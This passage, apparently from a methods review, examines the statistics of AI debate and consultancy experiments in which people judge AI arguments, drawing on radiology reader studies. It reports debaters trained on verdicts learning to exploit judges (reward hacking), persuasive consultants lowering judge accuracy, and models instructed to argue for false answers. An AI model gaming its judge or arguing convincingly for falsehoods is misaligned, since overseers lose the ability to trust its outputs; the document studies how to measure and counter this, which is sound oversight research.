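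Frozen transcripts also prevent judges from ending a debate too soon, which Michael and colleagues blame for a third of the mistakes in human debates. An experiment that uses frozen transcripts would therefore overestimate how well judges do when they control the length of the debate.

A reasonable compromise is to use live debates for the main comparison, then show some of the transcripts to new judges. These judges would read answers to another judge's questions, but their verdicts would show how much of the original variation came from the transcripts.

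### Assistants that learn from their judges

Unlike a scanner, a language model can learn to produce output that people find convincing, because developers can use judges' verdicts on its arguments as a reward in training. An experiment run before this training measures the assistant's benefit only at that time. The confidence interval accounts for the use of other judges and questions, but not for changes in the assistant.

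Khan and colleagues studied a mild form of this pressure. They had models write several arguments and submit the one another model rated most persuasive, or revise an argument after criticism. With a language model as the judge, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one, but more persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts. Michael and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared skilled people with GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were people and less accurate when the consultants were, though neither difference was statistically significant on its own.

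Choosing the best of 16 arguments optimizes a debater much less strongly than training it on thousands of verdicts would. Khan and colleagues also point out that their models had already been trained in ways that encouraged honesty, so the results may not apply to deceptive models.

In 2026, a set of image experiments varied the pressure directly. A small neural network, trained on random parts of images, had to classify an image from 4 of its 36 squares. In consultancy, an agent proposed a class and chose the squares most likely to make the network accept it. As the agent searched harder for persuasive squares, its proposals became 3% to 23% less accurate across six sets of images. In debate, an opponent chose some of the squares, and accuracy stayed about the same. But debate was never more than 3% better than consultancy with randomly chosen squares, so the opponent mostly prevented manipulation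 and added little information. When the researchers trained the network on the evidence that each protocol produced, debate was no longer clearly better than consultancy.

Training debaters on verdicts has given similarly mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. It also compares one-round debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads separate arguments from two consultants. The two formats look identical to the judge, but verdicts were more accurate when the models had trained for debate. The benefit of debate can therefore depend on how developers trained the assistant, and comparing the formats using untrained models would miss this.

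*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested a large model on difficult mathematics questions, with a fixed language model as the judge. Reward hacking here means learning to win the judge's approval without giving better answers. Debate training slowed reward hacking and reached higher accuracy than training without an opponent. Hacking was faster with a weaker judge, but an extra round of debate offset this. The paper warns that hacking is probably still the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters, for example with the 150-word limit it used. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) also found that training debaters against a weaker model raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters again learned to exploit the judge.

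Human judges may be harder or easier to exploit than these models. An experimenter could find out by saving the assistant at several stages of training and treating each stage as a condition in a multi-reader study. The judges should be people whose verdicts were not used in the training. A steady fall in their accuracy across stages would be a clear warning, even if they were still more accurate with the fully trained assistant than with no assistance.

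### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for a protocol that developers will use in training. Their example is a judge who always believes the AI, and so is as accurate as the AI itself. In their test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer on over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. But a judge who always believes the AI rewards lies as much as the truth, so the AI has no reason to stay truthful.

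Their alternative is the agent score difference:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

*p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the right answer when the AI argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer when the AI argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.29. For a judge who believes everything the AI argues, both probabilities are 1 and the score is 0.

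In a small test with 100 mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate scored highest, and consultancy scored lower than the judge working without help. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that such tests assume today's models, when told to lie, imitate a dishonest AI reasonably well.

Michael and colleagues' results show how the choice of measure can matter. This table uses the share of judges who sided with the AI or person in place of the judge's probability. The figure for truthful human consultants assumes that exactly half were truthful.

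| Condition | Judges persuaded by the truth | Judges persuaded by a lie | Accuracy | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 16% | 84% | 1.66 |
| AI consultancy | 74% | 13% | 80% | 1.74 |
| AI debate | 78% | 22% | 78% | 1.27 |
| Human consultancy | 88% | 40% | 74% | 0.79 |

AI consultancy ranks first on the new measure, mainly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. The ranking reverses because the measure uses a logarithm that depends on the ratio between the judge's probabilities of believing true and false claims. A judge who believes 20% of true claims and 10% of false ones would score 0.69, more than twice the score of a judge who believes 80% and 60%, despite being less accurate if half the claims are true.

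Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' experiments use another version, based on Brier scores (squared errors in the judge's probabilities), because a logarithm becomes infinite at a probability of zero. As they write it, the formula simplifies to 2 × [*p*(true) − *p*(false)]. If the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, the average probability that the judge gives the right answer is ½ + [*p*(true) − *p*(false)] / 2, so this average and the Brier version always rank protocols in the same order. Sudhir and colleagues' objection to accuracy therefore applies when the AI chooses which side to argue, but much less to experiments like Michael and colleagues' and Khan and colleagues', which assigned the sides at random.

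Reporting *p*(true) and *p*(false) separately is more useful than combining them, as with results for flawed and sound outputs, and it also shows a developer how well lying works. Even when the average is good, lying can work better than telling the truth on some questions, and a capable model may learn to recognize them. Finding out how common such questions are requires several judges for each question, some shown an honest argument and others a dishonest one.

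## Debates that challenge what judges already believe: many judges, few topics

The judges in the QuALITY experiments had no opinion about a story they hadn't read, but people who oversee an AI often have opinions that a debate may have to change. In two experiments, researchers sorted judges by what they believed about a subject, then asked for a verdict before and after the AI argued.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges

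Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters or the consultant and could cite reference sources, and judges could ask it questions over three rounds. The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

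| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges were right 10 points more often after debate than after consultancy (*p* < 0.01), but they were already 1.8 points more accurate before the debates than before the consultancies. Measured by the gain in accuracy, debate's advantage was about 8 points overall and only 2 among sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues describe the benefit as most pronounced for mainstream judges, but their test for a difference between the two groups gave *p* = 0.13.

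Their regression models treat judges as a sample, but only in their general accuracy. One model lets the effect of debate differ between mainstream and sceptical judges, but none lets it vary between individual judges or includes a term for claims. Leaving out claims probably matters little, because each appeared in only about four debates and four consultancies. Uneven participation may matter more, because the average number of sessions per person implies that all 68 judges took part in consultancies but only about 51 in debates.

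All 121 claims are about one disease. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds climate change and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. Two subjects are still too few to predict how well debate would work on a third.

### One debate per person

Carro and colleagues covered more topics and gave each person only one debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten topics, including nuclear fusion, black holes and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft would be inclined to pick the false one. About half the participants held the correct general belief about their topic.

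Each participant chose a statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions.

| Condition | Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
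| Debate, later discussed with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, later discussed with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

*In the last two rows, "after" means after the debate but before the discussion. The groups add up to 493 people, although the paper gives a total of 507.*

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). The paper also suggests that the benefit carries over to related questions, because final accuracy was about the same (58.4%) when the second question was different. That evidence is weak, because the 95% interval for that figure runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

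In three of the conditions, people read a debate and answered the same question again before doing anything else. The share who answered correctly rose by 16, 11 and 4 points. Across the three conditions, 58 of the 324 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched to the wrong one, an average gain of 10 points. That average is a better estimate of the effect of debate than the paper's main result of 16 points, which comes from the condition with the largest gain.

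### What ten topics can support

The *p*-value of 0.028 comes from McNemar's test, which uses only the people who switched. In the main debate condition, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.003. Correcting for the number of tests in the paper raises it to 0.028.

The test treats the 92 judges as independent, but about nine of them judged each topic. A debater defending the truth about supersonic aircraft can point to Concorde, which may help all nine judges on that topic, while another topic may have no such convincing example. If ρ is the correlation between the changes in accuracy of two judges on the same topic, the standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. The design effect is 1 + 8.2ρ for the 92 judges and 1 + 31.4ρ for all 324.

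| ρ | Standard error, 92 judges | 95% interval for the gain | Standard error, 324 judges | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.1 to 27.5 | 2.8 | 3.9 to 16.4 |
| 0.05 | 5.9 | 3.0 to 29.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 to 20.2 |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 1.2 to 31.4 | 5.6 | −2.5 to 22.9 |
| 0.20 | 8.1 | −1.9 to 34.5 | 7.4 | −6.7 to 27.0 |

*All figures are in percentage points. The intervals use a t-distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, because the sample is ten topics.*

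Some evidence suggests that ρ is small. Carro and colleagues found a within-topic correlation of at most 0.04 for model judges, although this was for the judges' final answers rather than for how much those answers changed. The interval of 49% to 67% for the related questions accounts for topics and is no wider than one that ignores them, but intervals that account for topics tend to be too narrow when there are only ten. An estimate of ρ from 92 judges on ten topics would also have a standard error of at least 0.05, too large to reliably distinguish 0 from 0.1. Debate probably helped on topics like these, but the improvement could be anywhere from almost nothing to 20 points.

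The result also depends on the correction for multiple tests. Even with ρ = 0, an analysis of ten topic averages gives *p* = 0.009, which would not stay below 0.05 after a correction as large as the paper's. The main comparison arguably should not be corrected together with dozens of secondary ones, but researchers need to decide that before they collect the data.

The data are public, so other researchers can test the result without guessing ρ. For each topic, they would subtract the number of people who switched to the wrong answer from the number who switched to the right one. If debate had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. There are 1,024 ways to assign plus and minus signs to the ten differences, and the *p*-value is the share of them that give an overall change at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. If all ten topics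 improved, the *p*-value would be 0.002.

More judges would not solve the problem, because with ρ = 0.10, even an unlimited number of judges on the same ten topics would only reduce the standard error from 6.7 to 4.8 points. Spreading the original 92 judges over 46 topics would reduce it to 5.2. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, so they could have written two pairs for each of 50 topics and still had a related question to ask on the same topic.

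The choice of topics matters as well as their number. In all ten, the true general belief is that scientists have achieved something or are making progress, and the false one is that they haven't or can't. A debate that only made people more willing to believe in new technology would therefore raise accuracy on every topic. A better set would include some technologies that don't exist yet.

The answer key may also contain mistakes, since no subject experts checked the statements. For example, the key lists as false the view that 3D printing has not yet produced artificial human organs, but an expert might well defend that view. A mistake like this could affect a tenth of the data.

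### The judge's first answer as a baseline

Radiologists call a similar design sequential reading, in which a doctor rates a scan unaided, then sees the AI's output and immediately rates the scan again. The cardiology and breast ultrasound studies instead separated the two readings by weeks. Sequential reading is quicker and removes differences in doctors' ability and scans' difficulty from the comparison. An experiment with separate assisted and unassisted groups would need about 400 people to match the precision of Carro and colleagues' 92 judges.

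However, the second answer also benefits from a second look. Judges who expect help may not try hard the first time, which makes the help seem more valuable. Judges may also be reluctant to change an answer once they have committed to it. Researchers could measure the effect of the second look with a control group that answers twice with only a pause or a neutral text in between. Asking some judges for only a final answer would show whether committing to an early one makes a difference.

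First answers also show who changed their minds. These counts follow from the percentages in the two papers:

| Study and condition | Right at first, then switched | Wrong at first, then switched |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
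| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

In both studies, consultancy corrected wrong answers at least as often as debate did. Debate did better overall because fewer judges abandoned right answers. An opponent who exposes a dishonest argument would have this effect, and that explanation also fits the image experiments.

Researchers comparing two protocols need to decide in advance how to use the judges' first answers. Carro and colleagues' debate group happened to start at 41% and their consultancy group at 51%. Comparing only final answers gives debate an advantage of 9 points (*p* = 0.24), while comparing gains gives 19 points (*p* = 0.03). The larger figure is probably too high, because a group with an unlucky start tends to improve anyway. A regression that adjusts for this by predicting the final answer from the first answer and the protocol gives 12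 points (*p* = 0.09). All three *p*-values assume independent judges and are not corrected for multiple tests. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is therefore weaker than the contrast between one significant and one non-significant change suggests.

### When a panel decides

If three people give one verdict together, the panel takes the place of the judge in the analysis, and 216 people make 72 observations. Carro and colleagues formed 72 such panels after the experiment from people who had read the same debate, and counted their votes:

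| Rule | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The panels' accuracy rose 19 points, while that of the same 216 people individually rose 13. Voting would produce most of this difference even if the panel members learned nothing more. If each of three independent judges is right with probability *q*, the majority is right with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³, so a rise from 45% to 58% for individuals becomes a rise from 43% to 62% for panels. Voting improves accuracy when *q* is above 50% and reduces it when *q* is below 50%. After the debate, panels whose members mostly held the correct general belief were right 83% of the time by majority vote, and the other panels were right 42% of the time.

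Discussion made people more confident but no more accurate. After their debates, 127 people talked in groups of two to four for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. When a person instead discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, confidence rose from 71 to 76, but the rise in accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1% was not significant.

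For the human discussions, Carro and colleagues added up the changes in each chat room and flipped the signs of the room totals, the same test described above for topics. This correctly treats rooms as the sample. But they treat the answers judges gave before the discussion as independent because the judges hadn't yet talked to each other, even though people who have read the same debate can make the same mistake without talking.

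The experiment also can't show how much panels differ from one another, because each panel judged only one case. To measure that, researchers would have to keep panels together for many cases, with nobody serving on two panels.

### Why the model judges differed

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models. Without any instructions about what to believe, the models often did worse afterwards:

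| Model judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain (*p* = 0.044) and Gemma's loss (*p* < 0.01) are significant. The test for GPT-5.2 counts each debate twice, once for each order of the arguments, as if the two verdicts were independent. The paper analyzes more than 75,000 model decisions, but they cover the same ten topics as the human decisions.

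The larger models had less to learn because they already knew most of the facts. People started near 50%, so they could learn something new from a debate. A large part of the problem for the three small models was that they favoured whichever side went first. After the debate, Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side opened and 42% when the false side did.

To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers told the models what to believe about each topic. When given the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while people who held the false belief rose from 20% to 44%. But the researchers instructed the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model handled this conflict. Gemini 2.5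 Pro, with the same kind of instructions, rose from 4% to 20%.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the beliefs and backgrounds of their human participants. Its accuracy was 78.5% after debates written for those backgrounds, compared with 70.1% for the people. The debaters could cite reference sources, which may have given the judge information it lacked.

Panels of models benefited from discussion only when their members differed. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% (*p* = 0.006) for seven judges drawn from five models, with varied personas, but went from 51% to 48% for seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Requiring three copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49% to 44% (*p* = 0.022), mainly because panels that started with a correct majority switched to a wrong answer during discussion.

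## Four questions per person: right-or-wrong answers and thinly spread data

Carro and colleagues had hundreds of judges but only ten topics. Recchia and colleagues had 192 judges and 192 questions in the first of two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, but each judge answered only four questions.

### A model that was wrong one time in four

The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each subject had 48 questions, each with two possible answers. The researchers assembled the questions so that GPT-3.5, asked directly, was right exactly 75% of the time in every subject. Each judge got one question per subject, three that the model had answered correctly and one that it had not.

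The judges were online workers who knew the model was usually right. They gave a first answer alone, chatted with the model, and answered again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the chat.

After the chat, the judges averaged 71% (95% interval 68 to 74), significantly below the model's 75% (*p* = 0.007). Those who had read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%. The 95% interval for that 4-point difference runs from about −2 to 10 points, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial benefit from reading the arguments.

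When the model was wrong, the judges were right in 72 of 192 answers (37.5%). The overall average implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. An exploratory analysis found that reading both arguments made judges more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (*p* < 0.001). With about 96 such answers in each group, a simple test needs a gap of at least 23 percentage points between the groups to reach that significance level. The benefit was probably real, but confirming it requires a replication that specifies this comparison in advance.

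Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which a judge was right and the model had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer during the chat, so the judge had no error to catch. In 40, the judge got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. The other 12 included apparent misclicks and cases where the judge had learned nothing useful. Looking for contradictions would be much less effective against a model that lied consistently.

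### Competing against a fixed score

Because the researchers chose the questions so that the model would score 75%, the significance test can treat that score as exact. Every judge also saw three correct model answers and one wrong one, so no judge scored below the model because of an unlucky mix of questions.

Bowman and colleagues lacked this protection because they scored their model on the full sets of questions and their assisted judges on random samples of 100. An easy sample would have made the judges look better than the model. On the exam questions, the judges led the model by 10 points. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.4, the 95% interval for that lead is about 4 to 16 points, even if the conclusion covers only those four judges.

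The AI-alone score also depends on how researchers use the AI. Bowman and colleagues' model scored 57% on the exam questions with a plain prompt, 62% after seeing five solved examples, and 66% when it also reasoned step by step and a second model picked the best of 20 attempts. Recchia and colleagues used a plain prompt that asked for a single letter, so the judges lost to a model that was not performing at its best. The researchers later had GPT-3.5 imitate each judge's way of questioning on 72 similar questions. Imitating one judge, who had unusually long conversations, raised the model's score from 75% to 85%.

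The published figures are consistent with a test on the 192 judges' scores, which treats the questions as fixed. Allowing for the choice of questions makes little difference, since each has only about four answers. If two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the *p*-value rises from 0.007 to about 0.03. The conclusion still applies only to sets of questions on which the model is right three times out of four.

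### What four answers can show

Recchia and colleagues had planned to use mixed models with random effects for judges and questions, which estimate how much judges differ in ability and how much questions differ in difficulty. The model for right-or-wrong answers failed to converge, meaning the software could not find a best set of estimates. One of the models for judges' confidence gave a singular fit, which usually means the software estimated one of the variances as zero.

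The experiment's layout makes both problems likely. Each of the 192 judges answered four of the 192 questions, so the experiment observed 768 of the 36,864 possible pairings of judge and question, or 2%. With four answers marked right or wrong, a judge can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

Suppose judges' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. With four questions each, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 20.6 points, and the real differences would raise it only to 21.0. With 192 judges, the estimate of the scores' standard deviation has a standard error of about 1 point, so about a third of the time the data would show no differences in ability. With 48 questions per judge, the same differences would raise the standard deviation from 5.9 to 7.7 points, and 100 judges would be enough to detect the increase.

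It is even harder to tell whether some questions suit one protocol better, because each question had only about two answers per protocol. It is impossible to estimate how much the arguments' benefit varies from judge to judge, because no judge worked both with and without them.

Recchia and colleagues therefore also reported simpler models without the random effects, which treat all answers as independent. This assumption makes the comparison between the two groups of judges look too precise. But with four answers per person and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is only 1.15, so the standard error is about 7% too small. The simpler models usually make the comparison of answers before and after the chat look less precise than it is, because they ignore that the same person answered the same question twice. Where both versions of a model ran, they led to the same conclusions.

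If the number of answers is fixed, spreading them across many judges and questions gives the most precise average, because no single judge or question has much influence. However, researchers then learn almost nothing about which judges benefit from AI assistance, or on which questions.

### Forty-eight answers per person

In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, which the published version treats as the main one, 106 freelancers each answered the same 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they saw an answer that GPT-4 had written in advance, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also got a list of research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer.

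Judges with the lists scored 73% and judges without them 74% (*p* = 0.19). The 95% interval for the difference is roughly −3 to +1 points, so the lists cannot have helped much on these 48 questions. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. After their research, judges in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong.

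The spread of scores also suggests that judges deferred to the AI. If answers were independent, scores on 48 questions would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The standard deviation in the group without lists was 4 points, as one would expect if most people followed the AI and missed the same questions. Ten other people, outside the randomized comparison, researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers.

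The researchers recruited people in two waves and began paying $15 per correct answer in the second. The lists significantly reduced accuracy in the first wave (*p* = 0.027) but not in the second. This is weak evidence that the payments made a difference. The gap between the two waves in how far judges moved towards the right answer has a *p*-value of about 0.16.

That measure, the change in the log-odds a judge gives to the right answer, also shows how much the choice of statistical model can matter when each person gives many answers. The change was 1.00 with the lists and 1.17 without. A *t*-test with one number per judge gave *p* = 0.09, while a mixed model gave *p* = 0.010 for nearly the same difference.

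The mixed model's random effects for judges and questions allowed only for differences in overall level, so the model assumed that everyone in a group truly improved by the same amount. Its standard error of 0.060 implies that noise alone would give judges' average improvements a standard deviation of about 0.30, but the actual figure was about 0.49. The *t*-test includes this extra variation, so its *p*-value is more believable. A mixed model can include it too, if the analyst lets the size of the improvement vary between judges.

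Ignoring differences between judges has little effect on the standard error when each person answers four questions, but it can have a large effect when each answers 48. With 48 answers per person and a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same person, the design effect is 3.35, so a standard error that assumes independent answers should be 83% larger.

### Did Bowman's judges catch errors?

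Neither experiment reproduced Bowman and colleagues' result that assisted judges beat the model. Recchia and colleagues had already re-examined 399 of the original conversations about exam questions to understand that result, and they designed their first experiment to follow up on their findings. Judges had sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong (*p* = 0.013). In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 (*p* < 0.001). The conversations about short stories showed no such pattern.

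Their explanation is that judges answered the exam questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Bowman and colleagues' judges scored 57% alone, which is what they would score if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed among the four options on the other questions. If they instead took the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right 57% of the time on those questions, they would score 76%. Their actual score with the model was 75%. They could therefore have outscored both the model and their own unaided result without catching any of the model's errors. This advantage shrinks as models correctly answer more of the questions that judges know.

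The model would probably do somewhat worse on questions that people find hard, so deference may not explain the whole gain. The link between long conversations and wrong answers is also ambiguous, because hard questions may take more messages. A better test would compare judges who had long and short conversations about the same question. The 399 conversations come from four judges who all answered the same 100 questions, but the tests treat the conversations as independent. In one test, judges who sent more than one message were less accurate (*p* = 0.042), but that result would not be significant if the variance were only 8% larger. The result in the replication is much more robust.

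### Psychology's version of the problem

Psychologists have argued about how to treat people and questions as samples since before radiologists did. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticized language researchers who tested a few dozen words and drew conclusions about language in general. They treated their participants as a sample but not their words. He recommended a statistic called min *F*′, which combines an *F* value that treats only participants as a sample (*F*₁) with one that treats only words as a sample (*F*₂):

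min *F*′ = *F*₁ × *F*₂ / (*F*₁ + *F*₂)

In the aortic dissection study, *F* is 8.70 when only readers are treated as a sample and 5.48 when only patients are, so min *F*′ is 3.36 (*p* ≈ 0.08). The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method gives an *F* of 4.46. Min *F*′ is lower, and so more cautious, because it doesn't subtract the remainder that the reader and patient terms both contain.

Nearly 40 years later, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) found the same mistake widespread in social psychology. Their *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* recommends mixed models with crossed random effects, which have one set of effects for participants and another for stimuli. Recchia and colleagues had planned to use this kind of model.

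### Methods for right-or-wrong verdicts

*Evaluating MRMC Studies with Binary Endpoints* (Song, Xu and Xiong) reviews the options for radiology studies in which readers answer only yes or no.

To apply the Obuchowski-Rockette method to proportions, the analyst replaces each judge's AUC with her percent correct and otherwise proceeds as before. The method is simple, but its confidence intervals can extend below 0% or above 100%. It also needs judges who share cases, because it estimates how correlated their errors are. In the four-question experiment, only about one in 16 pairs of judges had any question in common.

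**The U-statistic method.** Gallas, Pennello and Myers (2007) calculate the variance directly from how often pairs of verdicts are both right. Suppose ten judges each assess the same 50 cases and are right 70% of the time. Verdicts by different judges on different cases are both right 49% of the time, which is 70% × 70%. Two verdicts by the same judge on different cases are both right 50% of the time, and the extra 0.01 is the variance between judges. Verdicts by different judges on the same case are both right 54% of the time, so the variance between cases is 0.05. The total variance of a single verdict is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which leaves 0.15 for everything else. The standard error of the average is therefore:

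√(0.01/10 + 0.05/50 + 0.15/500) = 0.048

Treating all 500 verdicts as independent would give 0.020. To compare two conditions, the analyst applies the same method to the difference between a judge's two verdicts on each case. The method assumes no particular distribution, but according to Song and colleagues, its estimates can be less stable than those of methods that assume one.

**Logistic models with crossed random effects.** These work with the log-odds of a correct verdict, so their predictions always lie between 0% and 100%:

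log-odds = μ + condition + judge + case + condition × judge + condition × case

These models can also include other information, such as a judge's experience. Song and colleagues warn that the models may fail to converge and that some researchers misread their output. Converting μ plus the condition effect back into a percentage gives the accuracy of a typical judge on a typical case, which differs from average accuracy. If the typical figure is 82% and the random effects have a combined standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, average accuracy is about 72%. Paliwal (2017), in *Generalized linear mixed models for analysis of cross-correlated binary data*, calls the performance of such models in typical reader studies "generally unknown" and questionable.

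The analyst can **cluster standard errors on both judge and case**. This means calculating the variance of the result once with answers grouped by judge and once with answers grouped by case, adding the two, and subtracting the variance calculated with each answer on its own, which the sum counts twice. This method doesn't require estimating how much judges or cases differ, so it can handle thin data. But it requires many judges and many cases, and with only a few judges, the standard errors tend to be too small.

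Clustering on judges alone is enough only if no two judges share a case. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* grouped its decisions by the pair of radiologists who made them, which would miss any similarity between the decisions of two pairs who read the same scan.

| Method | Main assumption | Weakness in small samples | Use with four questions per judge |
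|---|---|---|---|
| Obuchowski-Rockette | Normal judge effects, equal covariances | Intervals can leave the 0–100% range | Poor, as few judges share cases |
| U-statistic | Independent draws of judges and cases | Unstable variance estimates | Possible, using the pairs that exist |
| Logistic mixed model | Normal effects on the log-odds scale | Singular fits, failure to converge | Often fails |
| Two-way clustering | Many judges and many cases | Standard errors too small | Good |

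Another option is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples of judges and cases from the data. Song and colleagues caution that it can give the wrong variance when there are few judges or cases, or when accuracy is close to 100%. A newer software package, *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Analysis of Binary Diagnostic Tests*, compares sensitivity and specificity using conditional logistic regression, but it requires every reader to read every case in every condition.

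Clustering on both judge and question would have been a good replacement for the failed models in the four-question experiment, because it had 192 judges and 192 questions. When six judges all assess the same 100 cases, Obuchowski-Rockette is safer.

### How often the AI is wrong

The share of cases the AI gets wrong affects an oversight experiment much as the share of patients with a disease affects a radiology study. Catching an AI error is like detecting a disease, and accepting a right answer is like clearing a healthy patient. Marra (2024) explains in *G4 & the balanced metric family* that the chance that a positive result is correct depends mathematically on how common a disease is, but sensitivity and specificity do not.

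If *e* is the share of cases on which the AI is wrong, then:

overall accuracy = (1 − *e*) × accuracy when the AI is right + *e* × accuracy when the AI is wrong

This table shows what would happen with other error rates, assuming that the 82% and 37.5% from Recchia and colleagues' first experiment stay the same and that judges working alone always score 55%.

| AI wrong on | AI alone | Assisted judges | Lead over AI | Gain over working alone | Right when they overrule the AI |
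|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 80% | −15 | +25 | 10% |
| 10% | 90% | 78% | −12 | +23 | 19% |
| 25% (actual) | 75% | 71% | −4 | +16 | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | +10 | +5 | 68% |

The same judges are less accurate than the AI when it is wrong on 25% of cases, equally accurate when it is wrong on 32%, and more accurate when it is wrong on 50%. The more reliable the AI is, the more it seems to help people who would otherwise work alone, and the more they reduce the accuracy of the final answers by overruling it.

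The ranking of two protocols can also reverse depending on how often the model is wrong. If the arguments for both answers raised accuracy by 23 points where the model was wrong, the overall difference of 4 points implies that they lowered it by about 2 points where the model was right. That loss could easily be due to chance. But if both figures are correct, the arguments would reduce overall accuracy if the model were wrong on fewer than about 9% of questions. According to Recchia and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found that when weaker language models judged stronger ones, debate helped where the stronger model was wrong and hurt where it was right.

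In consultancy experiments, the AI is usually wrong half the time, which gives a more precise estimate of how often judges catch its errors than a lower error rate would. With 768 answers, the margin of error for this estimate is about ±5 points, compared with ±7 if the AI is wrong a quarter of the time and ±16 if it is wrong 5% of the time. Researchers can then use the formula to estimate overall accuracy for a more realistic error rate, much as radiologists do after adding extra patients with a disease to a study.

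However, judges may catch fewer errors when they trust the AI more. A judge who knows that the AI defends a wrong answer half the time has little reason to defer to it, so such an experiment can't measure the deference that Recchia and colleagues were studying. The errors also differ, because an AI assigned a wrong answer to defend could often have answered correctly. In "open consultancy", the AI chooses which answer to defend, so its errors are its own mistakes, and they probably fall on harder questions. Reweighting the results from one kind of error won't reliably predict how well judges catch the other.

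## Critiques that help people find errors: many flaws per case and no certain truth

A verdict on a multiple-choice question is either right or wrong, but someone reviewing a long summary or a program may find some flaws, miss others and object to things that are fine. Researchers testing AI-written critiques have to score all of this, usually without a complete list of the flaws.

### Critiques of summaries

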